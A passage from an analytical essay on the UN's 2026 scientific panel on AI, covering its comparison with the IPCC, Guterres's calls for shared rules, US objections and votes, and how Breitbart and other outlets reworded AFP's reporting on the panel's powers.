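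Other governments ignored the report without legal penalty. At the UN climate conference in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not let the conference "welcome" the report's findings. The United States left the Paris Agreement two years later but rejoined in 2021.

It is hard to say how much difference the report made, because governments had already promised in Paris to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century, renewable energy was getting cheaper, and 2019 was a year of large climate protests. Its clearest contribution was the date 2050, which officials and campaigners who wanted faster cuts could cite as the scientific requirement for a goal their governments had already endorsed.

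Both supporters and critics of the IPCC analogy can use this story. A supporter would stress that elected governments asked for the report, Parliament passed the British law, and countries that disagreed made their own choices. A critic would stress that a document with no legal force helped shape laws that affect the price of energy and the cars people can buy. By the time British voters heard of the target, it carried the authority of science and was harder to argue against.

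The IPCC's early history also supports the critic's forecast that the Panel is a step towards binding global rules (C3). Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, four years after the IPCC was created. If the Panel followed the same course, the forecast would come true around 2030. But many governments already wanted a climate treaty when they set up the IPCC, and the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention. The current US government rejects global governance of AI altogether, which makes the same outcome much less likely for AI.

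### The United States and the IPCC

On 7 January 2026, about five weeks before the vote on the Panel, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists both the IPCC and the UN climate convention. In a fact sheet quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026), the White House accused many of the 66 of promoting "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". Reports that the United States decided to leave the IPCC are therefore correct, although what leaving means needs qualification.

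The IPCC has no procedure for withdrawal. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part, so a government that wants to leave stops attending, nominating authors and paying. The United States had already begun to do this, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the decision. In March 2025 it missed an IPCC plenary for the first time since 1988, and it contributed nothing to that year's budget. The country had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, or roughly $67 million. American scientists are still involved, and Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from US institutions in the current assessment, nominated through other channels and partly supported by philanthropists.

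The United States had a say over every line of the IPCC's summaries and gave it up, so a similar right over the AI panel's reports would probably not have won the administration's support. The administration objects to the policies that follow from the IPCC's reports, and the lack of an approval step in the AI panel's resolution is at most a secondary concern.

Trump did not put the atomic radiation committee on the list. This suggests the administration objects only to UN scientific assessments that it associates with policies it opposes. The evidence is weak, though, because the review of international organisations was still going on, according to the memorandum.

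## What Guterres and the US government said, and how states voted

The phrase most often used to sum up the advisory framing, "Not UN's role to regulate AI", is a news agency's wording, not a quotation from Guterres. Later in 2026 he asked governments for shared rules, and then for a global framework with independent oversight. American officials rejected that whole approach. They have said little about the Panel itself, and most of what they have said came in a single statement in February.

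### The interview of 18 February

PTI's reporter used the phrase twice in the article, each time without quotation marks and next to a description of the Global Dialogue. Guterres's direct quotes in ThePrint's copy are milder. He said the Dialogue would be a "platform where everybody can come and everybody can discuss", and that people there might "eventually come to some possible consensus" on AI's opportunities and risks. He described the Panel separately, as a "totally independent and universal" body that could tell the world where AI stood.

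As published, the disclaimer is about a meeting of governments and covers the Panel only by implication. That inference is reasonable, because if a forum of ministers is not meant to regulate, the Panel's 40 unpaid experts presumably aren't either.

Neither PTI nor the UN appears to have published a full transcript. The exact words would help with A3, the claim that the UN does not seek to regulate AI, because PTI's paraphrase doesn't settle what the UN's aims are. Someone who says "it is not our role" is describing who should do the regulating, and may still hope that governments will regulate heavily.

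The paraphrase fits what UN officials said before the interview. In September 2025 Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's envoy for technology, called it "a misrepresentation" to suggest that the UN was getting into AI regulation, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. "The regulation stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions," Gill said. The UN would instead provide "platforms for international cooperation."

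### When Guterres mentioned the IPCC

In July 2023, 14 months before the advisory body's report, Guterres addressed the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN entity, and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IPCC as examples of what might inspire it. He did not compare the Panel to the IPCC at his press conference on 4 February or in his opening speech in New Delhi.

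The atomic energy agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites, the aviation organisation adopts standards that its member states are expected to apply, and the IPCC writes reports. Guterres wanted the new entity to do more than write reports. It was "to establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". His comparison may be cited in support of A2, the claim that the Panel follows the IPCC model, but he made it while proposing something stronger.

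Governments then created the weakest of the three types, which is evidence against describing the Panel as centralised global control. But the Secretary-General was open to international monitoring of AI from the start, and he described the advisory body that went on to propose the Panel as "a first step".

### What Guterres has asked for

In New Delhi on 19 February, the day after PTI published its interview, Guterres said that the Global Dialogue should "advance on common safety measures", which he called the foundation for interoperability (Guterres, 2026, *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). The idea is that a regulator in one country could rely on a safety test done in another. He also said that no child should be a test subject for "unregulated AI", which suggests he cares whether AI is regulated.

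The next day he warned that without a common baseline, regions would end up with incompatible policies and technical standards. He said countries could align their "technical baselines" with guidance from the Panel and the Global Dialogue. A baseline might be just an agreed way of measuring how often a model makes errors, or a minimum that every product has to meet. UN News reported that he also wanted meaningful human oversight of every high-stakes decision in justice, healthcare and credit. If a government wrote that into law, a bank that uses software to turn down loans would have to change how it works.

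His most explicit reference to regulation came earlier, at the Security Council in September 2025, when he set governments four priorities, one of which was to build coherent global regulatory frameworks. That wording comes from Mishra's article for the UN's own news service, *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, which does not put it in quotation marks. Each side's favourite phrase may therefore be a paraphrase. Mishra does quote him directly as saying that the world had handled nuclear arms and aviation safety "by agreeing to rules, building institutions, and insisting on human dignity".

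When Guterres launched the Global Dialogue a day later, he called it an "inclusive, stable home for AI governance coordination efforts". According to the speech text published by the United Nations, he added that it would complement the work of the OECD, the G7 and regional organisations. This is some evidence against C2, the claim that the Panel puts AI under the UN's sole direction, because someone who wanted sole control would be unlikely to promise to work alongside other organisations.

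Guterres made more specific requests on 1 July 2026, when he introduced the Panel's preliminary report. He drew "a single lesson" from it, which was that without "shared rules", governments and the public would lose influence over AI as it advanced. He told governments, "Do not wait." According to the United Nations text, he then handed over to the co-chairs "in full respect for the Panel's independence".

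The Panel's reports must be non-prescriptive, but the Secretary-General can prescribe policy while standing beside its co-chairs. He and the Panel are formally separate, and in March he had told its members that they were independent even of the United Nations. Still, a television viewer would have heard the science and the call for rules at the same event, minutes apart. The Panel will probably have most of its political influence this way, and neither "IPCC-style advice" nor "centralised global control" describes that well.

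Five days later, at the opening of the Global Dialogue in Geneva, Guterres said that the Panel would supply the evidence and that the Dialogue "must now give the world direction" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He asked for common baselines for frontier systems (the most advanced AI models) and common methods of evaluating and verifying their risks.

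He also addressed companies directly. Under his AI Child Safety Pledge, companies would not release a system accessible to children unless it had child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. They would also have to detect, report and remove sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to human support. He had recently asked major AI companies to publish the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. None of this is binding, but a national regulator could turn most of it into law with little redrafting.

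Later that month, he told China's main AI conference in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies", according to UN News (2026). He said much the same in most of his speeches that year. He was objecting to who makes the rules, and he assumed that there would be rules.

The request that fits worst with the February headline is Guterres's call for a multilateral framework to manage AI risk, which he proposed in the General Assembly on 22 September. At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he said governments should develop it within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures,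 testing and basic requirements for oversight.

A day later he explained the Panel's role to the Security Council. He said the Global Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives all of them the same evidence, and "We must use them to build effective cooperation". By this he meant common baselines, methods of verification and, in time, the framework with independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI companies should meet the same standard of accountability as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. Companies in those industries generally need a government licence or approval before they can operate or sell.

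Guterres's speech of 24 November is better evidence than anything he said in February for C3, the forecast that the Panel is a step towards binding global rules. It isn't conclusive, because a "framework" can be a treaty or a voluntary code, and "independent oversight" could come from a UN agency, a new body or private testing firms that governments accredit.

### The weapons treaty

On lethal autonomous weapons, Guterres has always been clear that he wants binding law. He wants a treaty to ban these weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. In July 2023 he said that governments should finish negotiating it by 2026, and he repeated that date in September 2025. In late November 2026 he was still urging governments to start the negotiations.

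The treaty gives some idea of how much influence a Secretary-General has over governments, though it is not a direct test of the Panel or the Global Dialogue, because military AI is outside the remit of both. Guterres had a specific proposal, a deadline and, by his account, the support of many experts, but after more than three years he was still asking governments to start.

Guterres has not always kept to the exclusion himself. At the 4 February press conference, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked how the Panel would deal with AI in war zones such as Gaza, a subject the resolution rules out. According to the United Nations transcript, he named the weaponisation of AI as a major concern and hoped that the Panel would be "a very important instrument to clarify what exactly is happening". A government worried about the UN stretching its mandates could fairly quote that answer.

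### Does the UN seek to regulate AI?

Of the Panel, A3 is true. Its members have no power to make rules, and Guterres has consistently described their job as supplying evidence.

The UN's 193 member governments disagree, so it is harder to say what the UN as an institution wants. At a Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026, the French foreign minister urged countries to write common rules within the UN. Russia's deputy ambassador replied that each state should decide on controls at the national level, according to 尚 and 谭's (2026) Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. The UN's own officials do keep to Gill's position that regulation is a matter for national authorities. A3 is a fair summary of their position as long as "regulate" means the UN itself writing and enforcing the rules.

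The claim is misleading about Guterres's own aims. He wants governments to agree on safety requirements, have someone independent check them, and hold companies to account, though he does not appear to want the UN Secretariat to license AI models. Under the definitions used here, such requirements become regulation once they are binding, and his comparisons with aviation and nuclear energy suggest he would welcome that. PTI's headline is accurate about who he thinks should regulate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that he doesn't want global rules.

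Guterres's wishes will soon matter less, because his second term ends on 31 December 2026 and the deadline he set for the framework falls during his successor's term.

### The General Assembly's two decisions

The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution in August 2025 without a vote. The United States was present and was willing to vote alone that morning. It requested a recorded vote on another text, about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. That text passed by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions.

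The US representative argued that the cooperation text distracted the UN from its core mission of keeping the peace. American officials made nearly the same argument about the Panel six months later. But the UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, records no American statement on the AI resolution. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc of developing countries, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus.

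The United States did not vote against creating the Panel when it had the chance, though its silence did not amount to support. Four weeks later, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council.

The vote on 12 February 2026 was about the 40 names, although Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, used it to object to the Panel's establishment "as currently constituted". The result was 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so the 117 in favour were about three-fifths of the membership. States miss General Assembly votes for many reasons, including small delegations and unpaid dues, so their absence is weak evidence of what they think.

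American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Cyprus welcomed the Panel on behalf of the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea. The governments of Israel and Australia probably did not think they were supporting central UN control of AI.

Ukraine was one of those 15 countries, but it abstained. Its representative had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. He said the expert had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies the expert as Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name and accept the other 39. The United Nations summary gives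 no reason for Paraguay's vote against or Tunisia's abstention.

### Is AI the UN's business?

Lovelace's statement contained four arguments against the Panel, some much better than others. They concern the UN's mandate, national sovereignty, the influence of authoritarian governments and how Guterres chose the members.

She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" important new technologies. Spain's representative, also speaking for Costa Rica, replied that AI creates an interdependence that needs "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself".

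That argument is about need, but Lovelace's was partly about legal competence, so the UN Charter is a better answer to it. Under Article 13, the General Assembly initiates studies and makes recommendations to promote international cooperation in fields including economic, social, educational and health matters. A panel that summarises AI research for governments comes close to what the article describes. AI also affects both security and human rights, so it is odd to argue that the UN should stay away from AI because it should stick to those two subjects.

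The objection is stronger as a point about priorities. At the press conference on 4 February, Sherwin Bryce-Pease of South African Broadcasting reminded Guterres that the UN expected to run out of money in July and asked how it could support a new panel. Guterres said he had no doubt that there would be funding for a purpose of global interest. Another reporter asked why he expected the United States to pay what it owed. "Obligations are obligations," he said. An organisation short of money has to choose what its staff work on, and a government can reasonably think that AI is the wrong choice, though the argument is less persuasive from a government whose own payments are in doubt.

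### Whose sovereignty?

Kratsios made the sovereignty argument most fully in New Delhi on 20 February. He said AI governance should reflect the needs of particular people, "so it must be local", and called international efforts "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". These faults are nearly opposite, since a purely symbolic effort takes nothing from anyone, and he needed to say which one he thought applied to the UN's efforts.

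The speech is also weaker evidence about the Panel than its timing suggests. Kratsios accused the Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", but he did not mention the Panel, although Guterres had announced its appointment at the same summit the day before. Kratsios supported some regulation. He favoured rules for particular uses and sectors, and the domestic policy frameworks he called "necessary" included protections for children and workers. He and Guterres want some of the same child-safety measures, though from different legislatures.

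The G77 also appeals to sovereignty, but to support the Panel. Its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered before the February vote, said that international frameworks on AI must uphold national sovereignty. The bloc wanted impartial scientific guidance so that developing countries could gain "technological autonomy" and design their own national policies. Without something like the Panel's reports, a health ministry with no AI specialists may depend largely on what the vendor tells it when deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system.

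The main disagreement is about what threatens a country's independence. The US government worries most about international bureaucracy, while many G77 governments worry most about relying on a few foreign companies. Kratsios knew that his audience shared the second worry, and offered American technology as the solution. A country could run American chips and models within its own borders, with help from US financing agencies, and keep its data at home. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes this as rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". Kratsios was promoting US exports as well as arguing from principle, which doesn't make his argument wrong. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by analysts at a Washington think tank who attended the summit, agrees with him that few countries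 could build everything themselves, but recommends that they spread their purchases among several suppliers and partners.

The sovereignty argument against the Panel is weak, because a government can ignore everything the Panel publishes. The argument would be stronger against the kind of framework Guterres proposed in November, particularly if access to foreign markets depended on joining it.

### Authoritarian influence

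Lovelace said that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that such regimes wanted to impose "controlled surveillance societies". This is C4, the worry that governments hostile to open societies could steer the Panel. Lovelace also assumed that states would be ceding authority to the Panel.

The assumption is wrong, but the worry about influence does not depend on it. China plainly wants the UN to matter more. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, told the Security Council in September 2025 that China supported a "central role" for the UN in AI governance. In November 2026 its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked governments to support the UN as the "main channel" for governing technology worldwide, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). After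 the February vote, China's representative urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Capacity-building is popular among developing countries, whose votes China often seeks, and focusing on it would draw attention away from subjects such as surveillance.

The means of control within the Panel are limited, because two or three of its 40 members could not get a report adopted against the opposition of more than 35 others. Two members are Chinese, Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Two are American, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. All members serve in a personal capacity, though it is fair to doubt how much that protects a scientist whose government expects loyalty. Ukraine's objection to Neznamov was a specific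 version of this doubt.

The EU and Britain took the problem seriously but did not reach the same conclusion as the US. Cyprus, speaking for the EU, called on the members to uphold the Panel's independence as "essential to its legitimacy". The British representative asked them to agree on how they would use evidence, write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. This response is more practical than an American boycott, because open procedures make it easier to see whether someone is slanting a report, while a boycott leaves fewer people watching for it.

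The authoritarian governments are not the main source of pressure for binding global rules. Before the General Assembly met in September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries, mostly European, called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China supported them (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Russia's demand that states set their own controls is closer to Kratsios's view than to France's.

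### How Guterres chose the members

The fourth American objection was to "the non-transparent way" Guterres had selected the Panel. On the day of the vote, Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the candidates had been independently reviewed. Mexico's representative praised the "reflection and diligence" of the selection and regretted that anyone had asked for a vote on the list.

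This argument has the best factual basis of the four. Guterres said who reviewed the candidates, but at his press conference he did not explain why these 40 were chosen over the other 2,560 or so. Calling the review "independent" is also generous, because it was done by ITU, UNESCO and an office in Guterres's own Secretariat, all three of which now supply the Panel's staff. Even the G77, which backed the list, was careful in its praise. It said selection should be "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based" and then complimented Guterres on the geographical spread.

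An opaque selection process can still produce a good panel, and the US, in its statement as reported, did not name any member as unqualified. Publishing the criteria and a short reason for each choice would have remedied the opacity. The objection does not support the claim that the panel amounts to centralised global control, because the panel's role is advisory however poorly its appointments were explained.

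### The Delhi Declaration

The day after Kratsios's speech, the United States endorsed the Delhi Declaration, the summit's closing statement, although it had stayed out of the joint text at the Paris summit a year earlier. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including China, the EU and every member of the G7. The declaration is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, but it also describes secure and trustworthy AI as "foundational" to public trust and refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks.

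Brookings takes the endorsement as a sign that the Trump administration may accept voluntary cooperation even though it rejects binding rules and new international bodies. That seems plausible, but it can't fully explain why the administration treated the Delhi Declaration differently from the Panel and the Global Dialogue, which are also non-binding.

One possible explanation is that the Delhi declaration was a single document, whereas the Panel has three-year terms and the Dialogue meets every year, with talks on "common understandings" due in 2027. Another is that the Delhi summit was about adoption and growth, which Kratsios wanted to talk about, while the UN's meetings give more time to risk. The third is the UN itself. In September 2025, American officials argued that it was the wrong venue for managing AI and that they would rather work with like-minded countries, according to Digital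 Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. But China signed in Delhi too, so a preference for like-minded partners does not explain the difference very well. The permanence of the UN process and the venue probably matter most.

### The American position since February

In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, described a slightly more flexible policy. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the administration still opposed frameworks from international governing bodies, but saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues and was talking to allies about certain national security threats. Later that month, Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of partner countries in Washington. *US rejects global AI governance* (2026),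 from the Indian news agency IANS, quotes him as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

Trump was blunter, telling the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The Department of Justice would watch the technology instead, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also said that the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all". This is some evidence that the administration sees the UN's work on AI and on climate as the same sort of project, and it makes comparing the Panel to the IPCC a liability in Washington.

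Trump's administration accepts a good deal of control over AI as long as Washington exercises it. Earlier that month he had boasted on social media of its "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. According to Roytburg, the administration had also labelled Anthropic, a leading American developer, a supply-chain risk and held up the release of one of its models. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that Trump also brought together AI executives in September to sign an agreement, mainly on self-regulation.

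The American companies were less united in supporting Trump. The day after his speech, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke at the Security Council's meeting on AI, alongside Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair. Earlier that month, Amodei had called for AI companies to slow down and for independent evaluators to have full access to the leading laboratories. Kratsios told the same meeting that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

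He also stated the American objection more carefully than he had a year before. In September 2025 he had rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", as Klare (2025) reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Now he said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The same publication also describes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, so the administration will evidently discuss AI risks with an authoritarian government when it can do so directly.

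The word "drift" turns a claim about the present into a forecast, which is much closer to C3. The founding resolution shows that the Panel makes no efforts to assert control, but the Panel's lack of powers doesn't refute a forecast of drift. Two months later, Guterres asked for a global framework with independent oversight and told governments to use the Panel to get there, which gave Kratsios a better example of drift than any in the resolution.

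## How the news reports described the panel

Breitbart's article of 20 February 2026 reuses AFP's wire copy from New Delhi and credits the agency. AFP's own text is still available on other sites, so Breitbart's additions can be identified. Those additions contain the strongest language about control. Two of them have no source in AFP's copy or in the speeches: that the Panel would implement governance at the UN's "sole direction", and that experts and industry should "obey directions". Other outlets, including the UN's own news service, were also careless with their wording.

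### Breitbart's additions to AFP's copy

AFP updated its story several times that day. Breitbart used the later copy, which The Star also reprinted.

| AFP's later copy | Breitbart | Nearest words from an official |
|---|---|---|
| A US warning against "centralised control" | A warning against centralised UN control | Kratsios: "bureaucracies and centralized control" |
| Nothing | "Unelected and unaccountable" | Lovelace: the "non-transparent way" the Panel was chosen |
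| The Panel "will work towards" science-led governance | The Panel implements governance at the UN's "sole direction" | Lovelace: AI governance is not for the UN "to dictate" |
| Nothing | Experts and industry urged to "obey directions" | Guterres: "contribute to the Panel's work" |
| The IPCC's relation to "global environmental policy" | The IPCC's efforts to "direct" that policy | None |

Inserting "UN" is the easiest change to defend. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI just before he mentioned centralized control, and he had criticised the UN's Global Dialogue by name earlier in the speech. But he did not say who would have that control. He then warned countries against building a "regulatory regime" for "the self-satisfaction of technocrats", which could apply to a national parliament as easily as to the UN. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*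 (2026) interprets the passage much as Breitbart did, but more carefully, giving "UN-led initiatives" as an example of what he opposed.

AFP also paraphrased him inexactly, reporting that he warned against centralised control "of generative AI", although his speech did not include the word "generative". The same story quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI on a different danger, that centralising AI "in one company or country, could lead to ruin".

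The words "unelected and unaccountable" are partly fair as opinion. No voter chose the Panel's members or the UN officials who support them, and there is no procedure for removing a member. But 117 governments voted for the members, and governments can review the whole arrangement in 2027. The phrase also implies that the Panel has power over people, which is in dispute. People seldom complain that scientists who write a report are unelected unless they think those scientists have power over them.

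C2, the claim that the Panel puts AI under the UN's sole direction, comes from the phrase "sole direction". AFP's phrase "will work towards" was already imprecise, because Guterres had used "science-led governance" to describe how countries should make policy, not a job for the Panel. In Breitbart's version, the Panel does the governing and no one else has a part in it. The closest American statement to C2 is Lovelace's remark about the UN dictating, which Newsday (2026) carried in an Associated Press (AP) report on the February vote. She rejected a role for the UN but did not say that the UN had claimed to be the only body with one. Guterres said in his opening speech that the Global Dialogue would give companies, academics and civil society a voice alongside every country.

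He also urged "Member States, industry and civil society to contribute to the Panel's work". If "obey directions" is based on that line, Breitbart reversed its meaning, because he was asking people to give the Panel information, not to take orders from it. He said "Science informs, but humans decide" in his second speech, according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive American news site.

AFP's editing may have made Breitbart's changes easier. AFP called the Panel an "advisory body" in its early copy but just "a group" in its later copy. A writer working only from the later copy would not have learned that the Panel's role is to advise. This might explain why someone misjudged the Panel's powers, but not where the instruction to obey came from.

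Breitbart was right to credit AFP, but the credit makes Breitbart's additions harder to notice. A reader who knows AFP as a mainstream news agency could reasonably assume that AFP reporters had heard someone in New Delhi tell industry to obey.

### The IPCC comparison in three versions

AFP first wrote that the Panel aimed to be to AI what the IPCC is to "global warming" (SpaceDaily, *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI*, 2026). In later copy, AFP changed "global warming" to "global environmental policy". Breitbart then referred to the IPCC's efforts to "direct" that policy.

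The first version is vague but harmless. The second is less accurate, because the IPCC assesses research on climate change, not on fishing or pesticides, and it informs policy but doesn't make it. AFP's editors may have meant only that governments use its reports. Breitbart's version contradicts the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy. The comparison was first used to explain that the Panel gives scientific advice. AFP moved it from science to policy, Breitbart then added the verb, and by that point it suggested the opposite.

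Other outlets also changed the comparison. A bullet point in Dhaka Tribune's *UN touts panel for human control of AI as leaders weigh message* (2026) reads "New panel mirrors climate change IPCC model", which overstates the similarity, since governments run the IPCC but not the Panel. AFP's separate story on the American speech, reprinted in SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), put the comparison in a sentence ending "Guterres said". A reader could easily think the comparison was his, but it does not appear in his opening speech or in UN News' report of his second.

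That AFP story also mentioned the Panel in the middle of Kratsios's remarks. Kratsios had not mentioned it himself, but this order makes him seem to be answering Guterres's announcement.

### What "human control" meant

In his speech of 20 February, Guterres said "our goal" was to turn human control of AI from a slogan into "a technical reality". According to UN News, he added that people must be able to understand how decisions are made, challenge them "and get answers".

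AFP's early headline was "UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI". A hurried reader could take this to mean that the panel's members would control AI. The quotation marks around "human control" show that the phrase is someone else's, but a headline has no room to explain it. Two Bangladeshi papers, the Asian Age (*UN touts panel for human control of AI*, 2026) and the Dhaka Tribune, dropped the marks.

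AFP reported in the first sentence of its story that the Panel itself aimed to "make human control a technical reality". But Guterres had said "our goal", which could mean the UN's goal or everyone's. The Panel summarises research, while engineers, companies and the governments that regulate them would have to put human control into practice.

The broadcaster News Central went further. The headline of its *UN Panel Calls for 'Human Control' of AI* (2026) attributes the demand to the Panel, which first met two weeks later, in March, according to UN News' *'The world is looking to you for clarity'* (2026). News Central's article describes the Panel's purpose as making human oversight "practically enforceable". Guterres's word was "technical", which describes how people build a system, while "enforceable" implies an authority that can make them build it that way.

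### Loose wording elsewhere

Outlets with no evident hostility to the UN made changes as large as Breitbart's. The UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (United Nations, 2026), gives the Panel's subject as AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts". AP's report in Newsday opened with "impacts and risks". *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (Desmarais, 2026), a Euronews article based partly on AP's copy, began with the risks alone, although it listed all three subjects further down. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), a project hosted by Norway's University of Agder, then summarised the Euronews article and said the UN had designed the Panel to assess the risks and "coordinate international regulation" of AI. Euronews had not reported any such regulatory role, and the founding resolution does not give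 the Panel one.

Desmarais also reported the vote alongside warnings from former Anthropic and OpenAI staff. This makes the Panel look like a response to that week's alarm, although governments had agreed to create it in 2024. The General Assembly established the Panel, but AP wrote that Guterres "established the panel". The difference matters to anyone who suspects UN officials of giving themselves new powers.

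Common Dreams, which was sympathetic to the UN, reported that the Trump administration opposed "centralized regulation", although Kratsios and AFP had used the word "control". It also reported that the Panel "is calling for a global AI governance framework", but the Panel had not yet met, and its mandate does not let it recommend policies. The writer probably confused the Panel with the advisory body that proposed it, which appears in the same sentence. An opponent could quote that sentence as proof that the Panel has an agenda.

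Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026) is almost identical to AFP's early copy, but in it the Panel helps governments "discuss" AI rather than regulate it. Either AFP corrected itself or an editor at one of the sites changed the word. "Discuss" is closer to the resolution. The whole line does not appear in a version AFP issued later that day, Forster's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI as leaders weigh message* (2026).

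UN staff wrote some of the phrases that best support the framing of the panel as centralised control. One is the remark by Lennon, of the UN's news service, about the urgency of regulating AI. The word "regulate" does not appear in the transcript of Guterres's press conference that day, 4 February. In July, the same news service reported, in an article that UNRIC republished, that he had appealed for "far-reaching, worldwide controls" on AI. He himself spoke of common baselines, safety tests and a pledge for companies. The writer may just have been hurrying, since the article also puts private funding for AI infrastructure at about $500 trillion, several times the world's yearly economic output. A day later, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) told journalists that UN leaders were "calling for global regulations". That is a defensible description of Guterres's aims, but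 it is hard to reconcile with February's headline that regulating AI was not the UN's role.

ThePrint published the PTI interview under that headline through an automatic feed, with a notice disclaiming responsibility for the content. Its editors therefore probably never considered whether the unquoted words in the headline were Guterres's.

The UN's summary of the February vote has a different fault, which is omission. It puts the American objection first and quotes the charge of overreach, but leaves out Lovelace's remark about the UN dictating, her warning about authoritarian regimes and her complaint that the selection was not transparent. That last complaint has the best factual basis of the American arguments.

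### Others who used the control framing

The claim that the UN was seeking control over AI predates the Panel. In the summer of 2024 Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, wrote for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, that the plans for a scientific panel and a policy dialogue looked like "a backroom UN power grab". She mainly cited UN negotiators' use of a "silence procedure", under which a text stands unless a government objects in time, and the objections from the United States, Europe, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. This made the process look bad, but it didn't show that a scientific panel would control anything. Canada, Australia and the EU's members welcomed the Panel in February 2026.

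In September 2025, after the launch of the Global Dialogue, a columnist for PJ Media (2025), a conservative American site, wanted the UN to have no power "whatsoever to oversee AI", and thought China would either bend any global body to its purposes or ignore it. The columnist quoted the UN technology envoy's denial that a power grab was under way and answered, "Fox. Henhouse." But the columnist objected to the UN more than to international control, and favoured having a small group of countries, including China, police rogue AI projects.

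A search for similar coverage from February 2026 found no clear case other than Breitbart. A few other outlets used some of the same vocabulary. New India Abroad's *U.S. champions AI sovereignty, innovation and opportunity at India AI Summit* (2026) contrasts the American position with "concentrated international control". New Kerala's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) uses "Global AI Control" in its page title, although the headline has "governance". Both outlets were describing what the United States opposed, and neither claimed that the Panel would give orders.

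Finding only one clear case doesn't show that the framing was rare. Web searches for English-language articles miss most television, radio, podcasts and social media, where an argument like this may spread further. They also exaggerate how many journalists independently used AFP's wording, because five newspapers reprinting one story amount to one piece of reporting. Measuring how often each framing appeared would require a defined sample of outlets and dates, with at least two people classifying the articles separately. Even that would not show how many people read each version, or whether Breitbart's writer misunderstood the Panel or meant to exaggerate.

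### The two framings side by side

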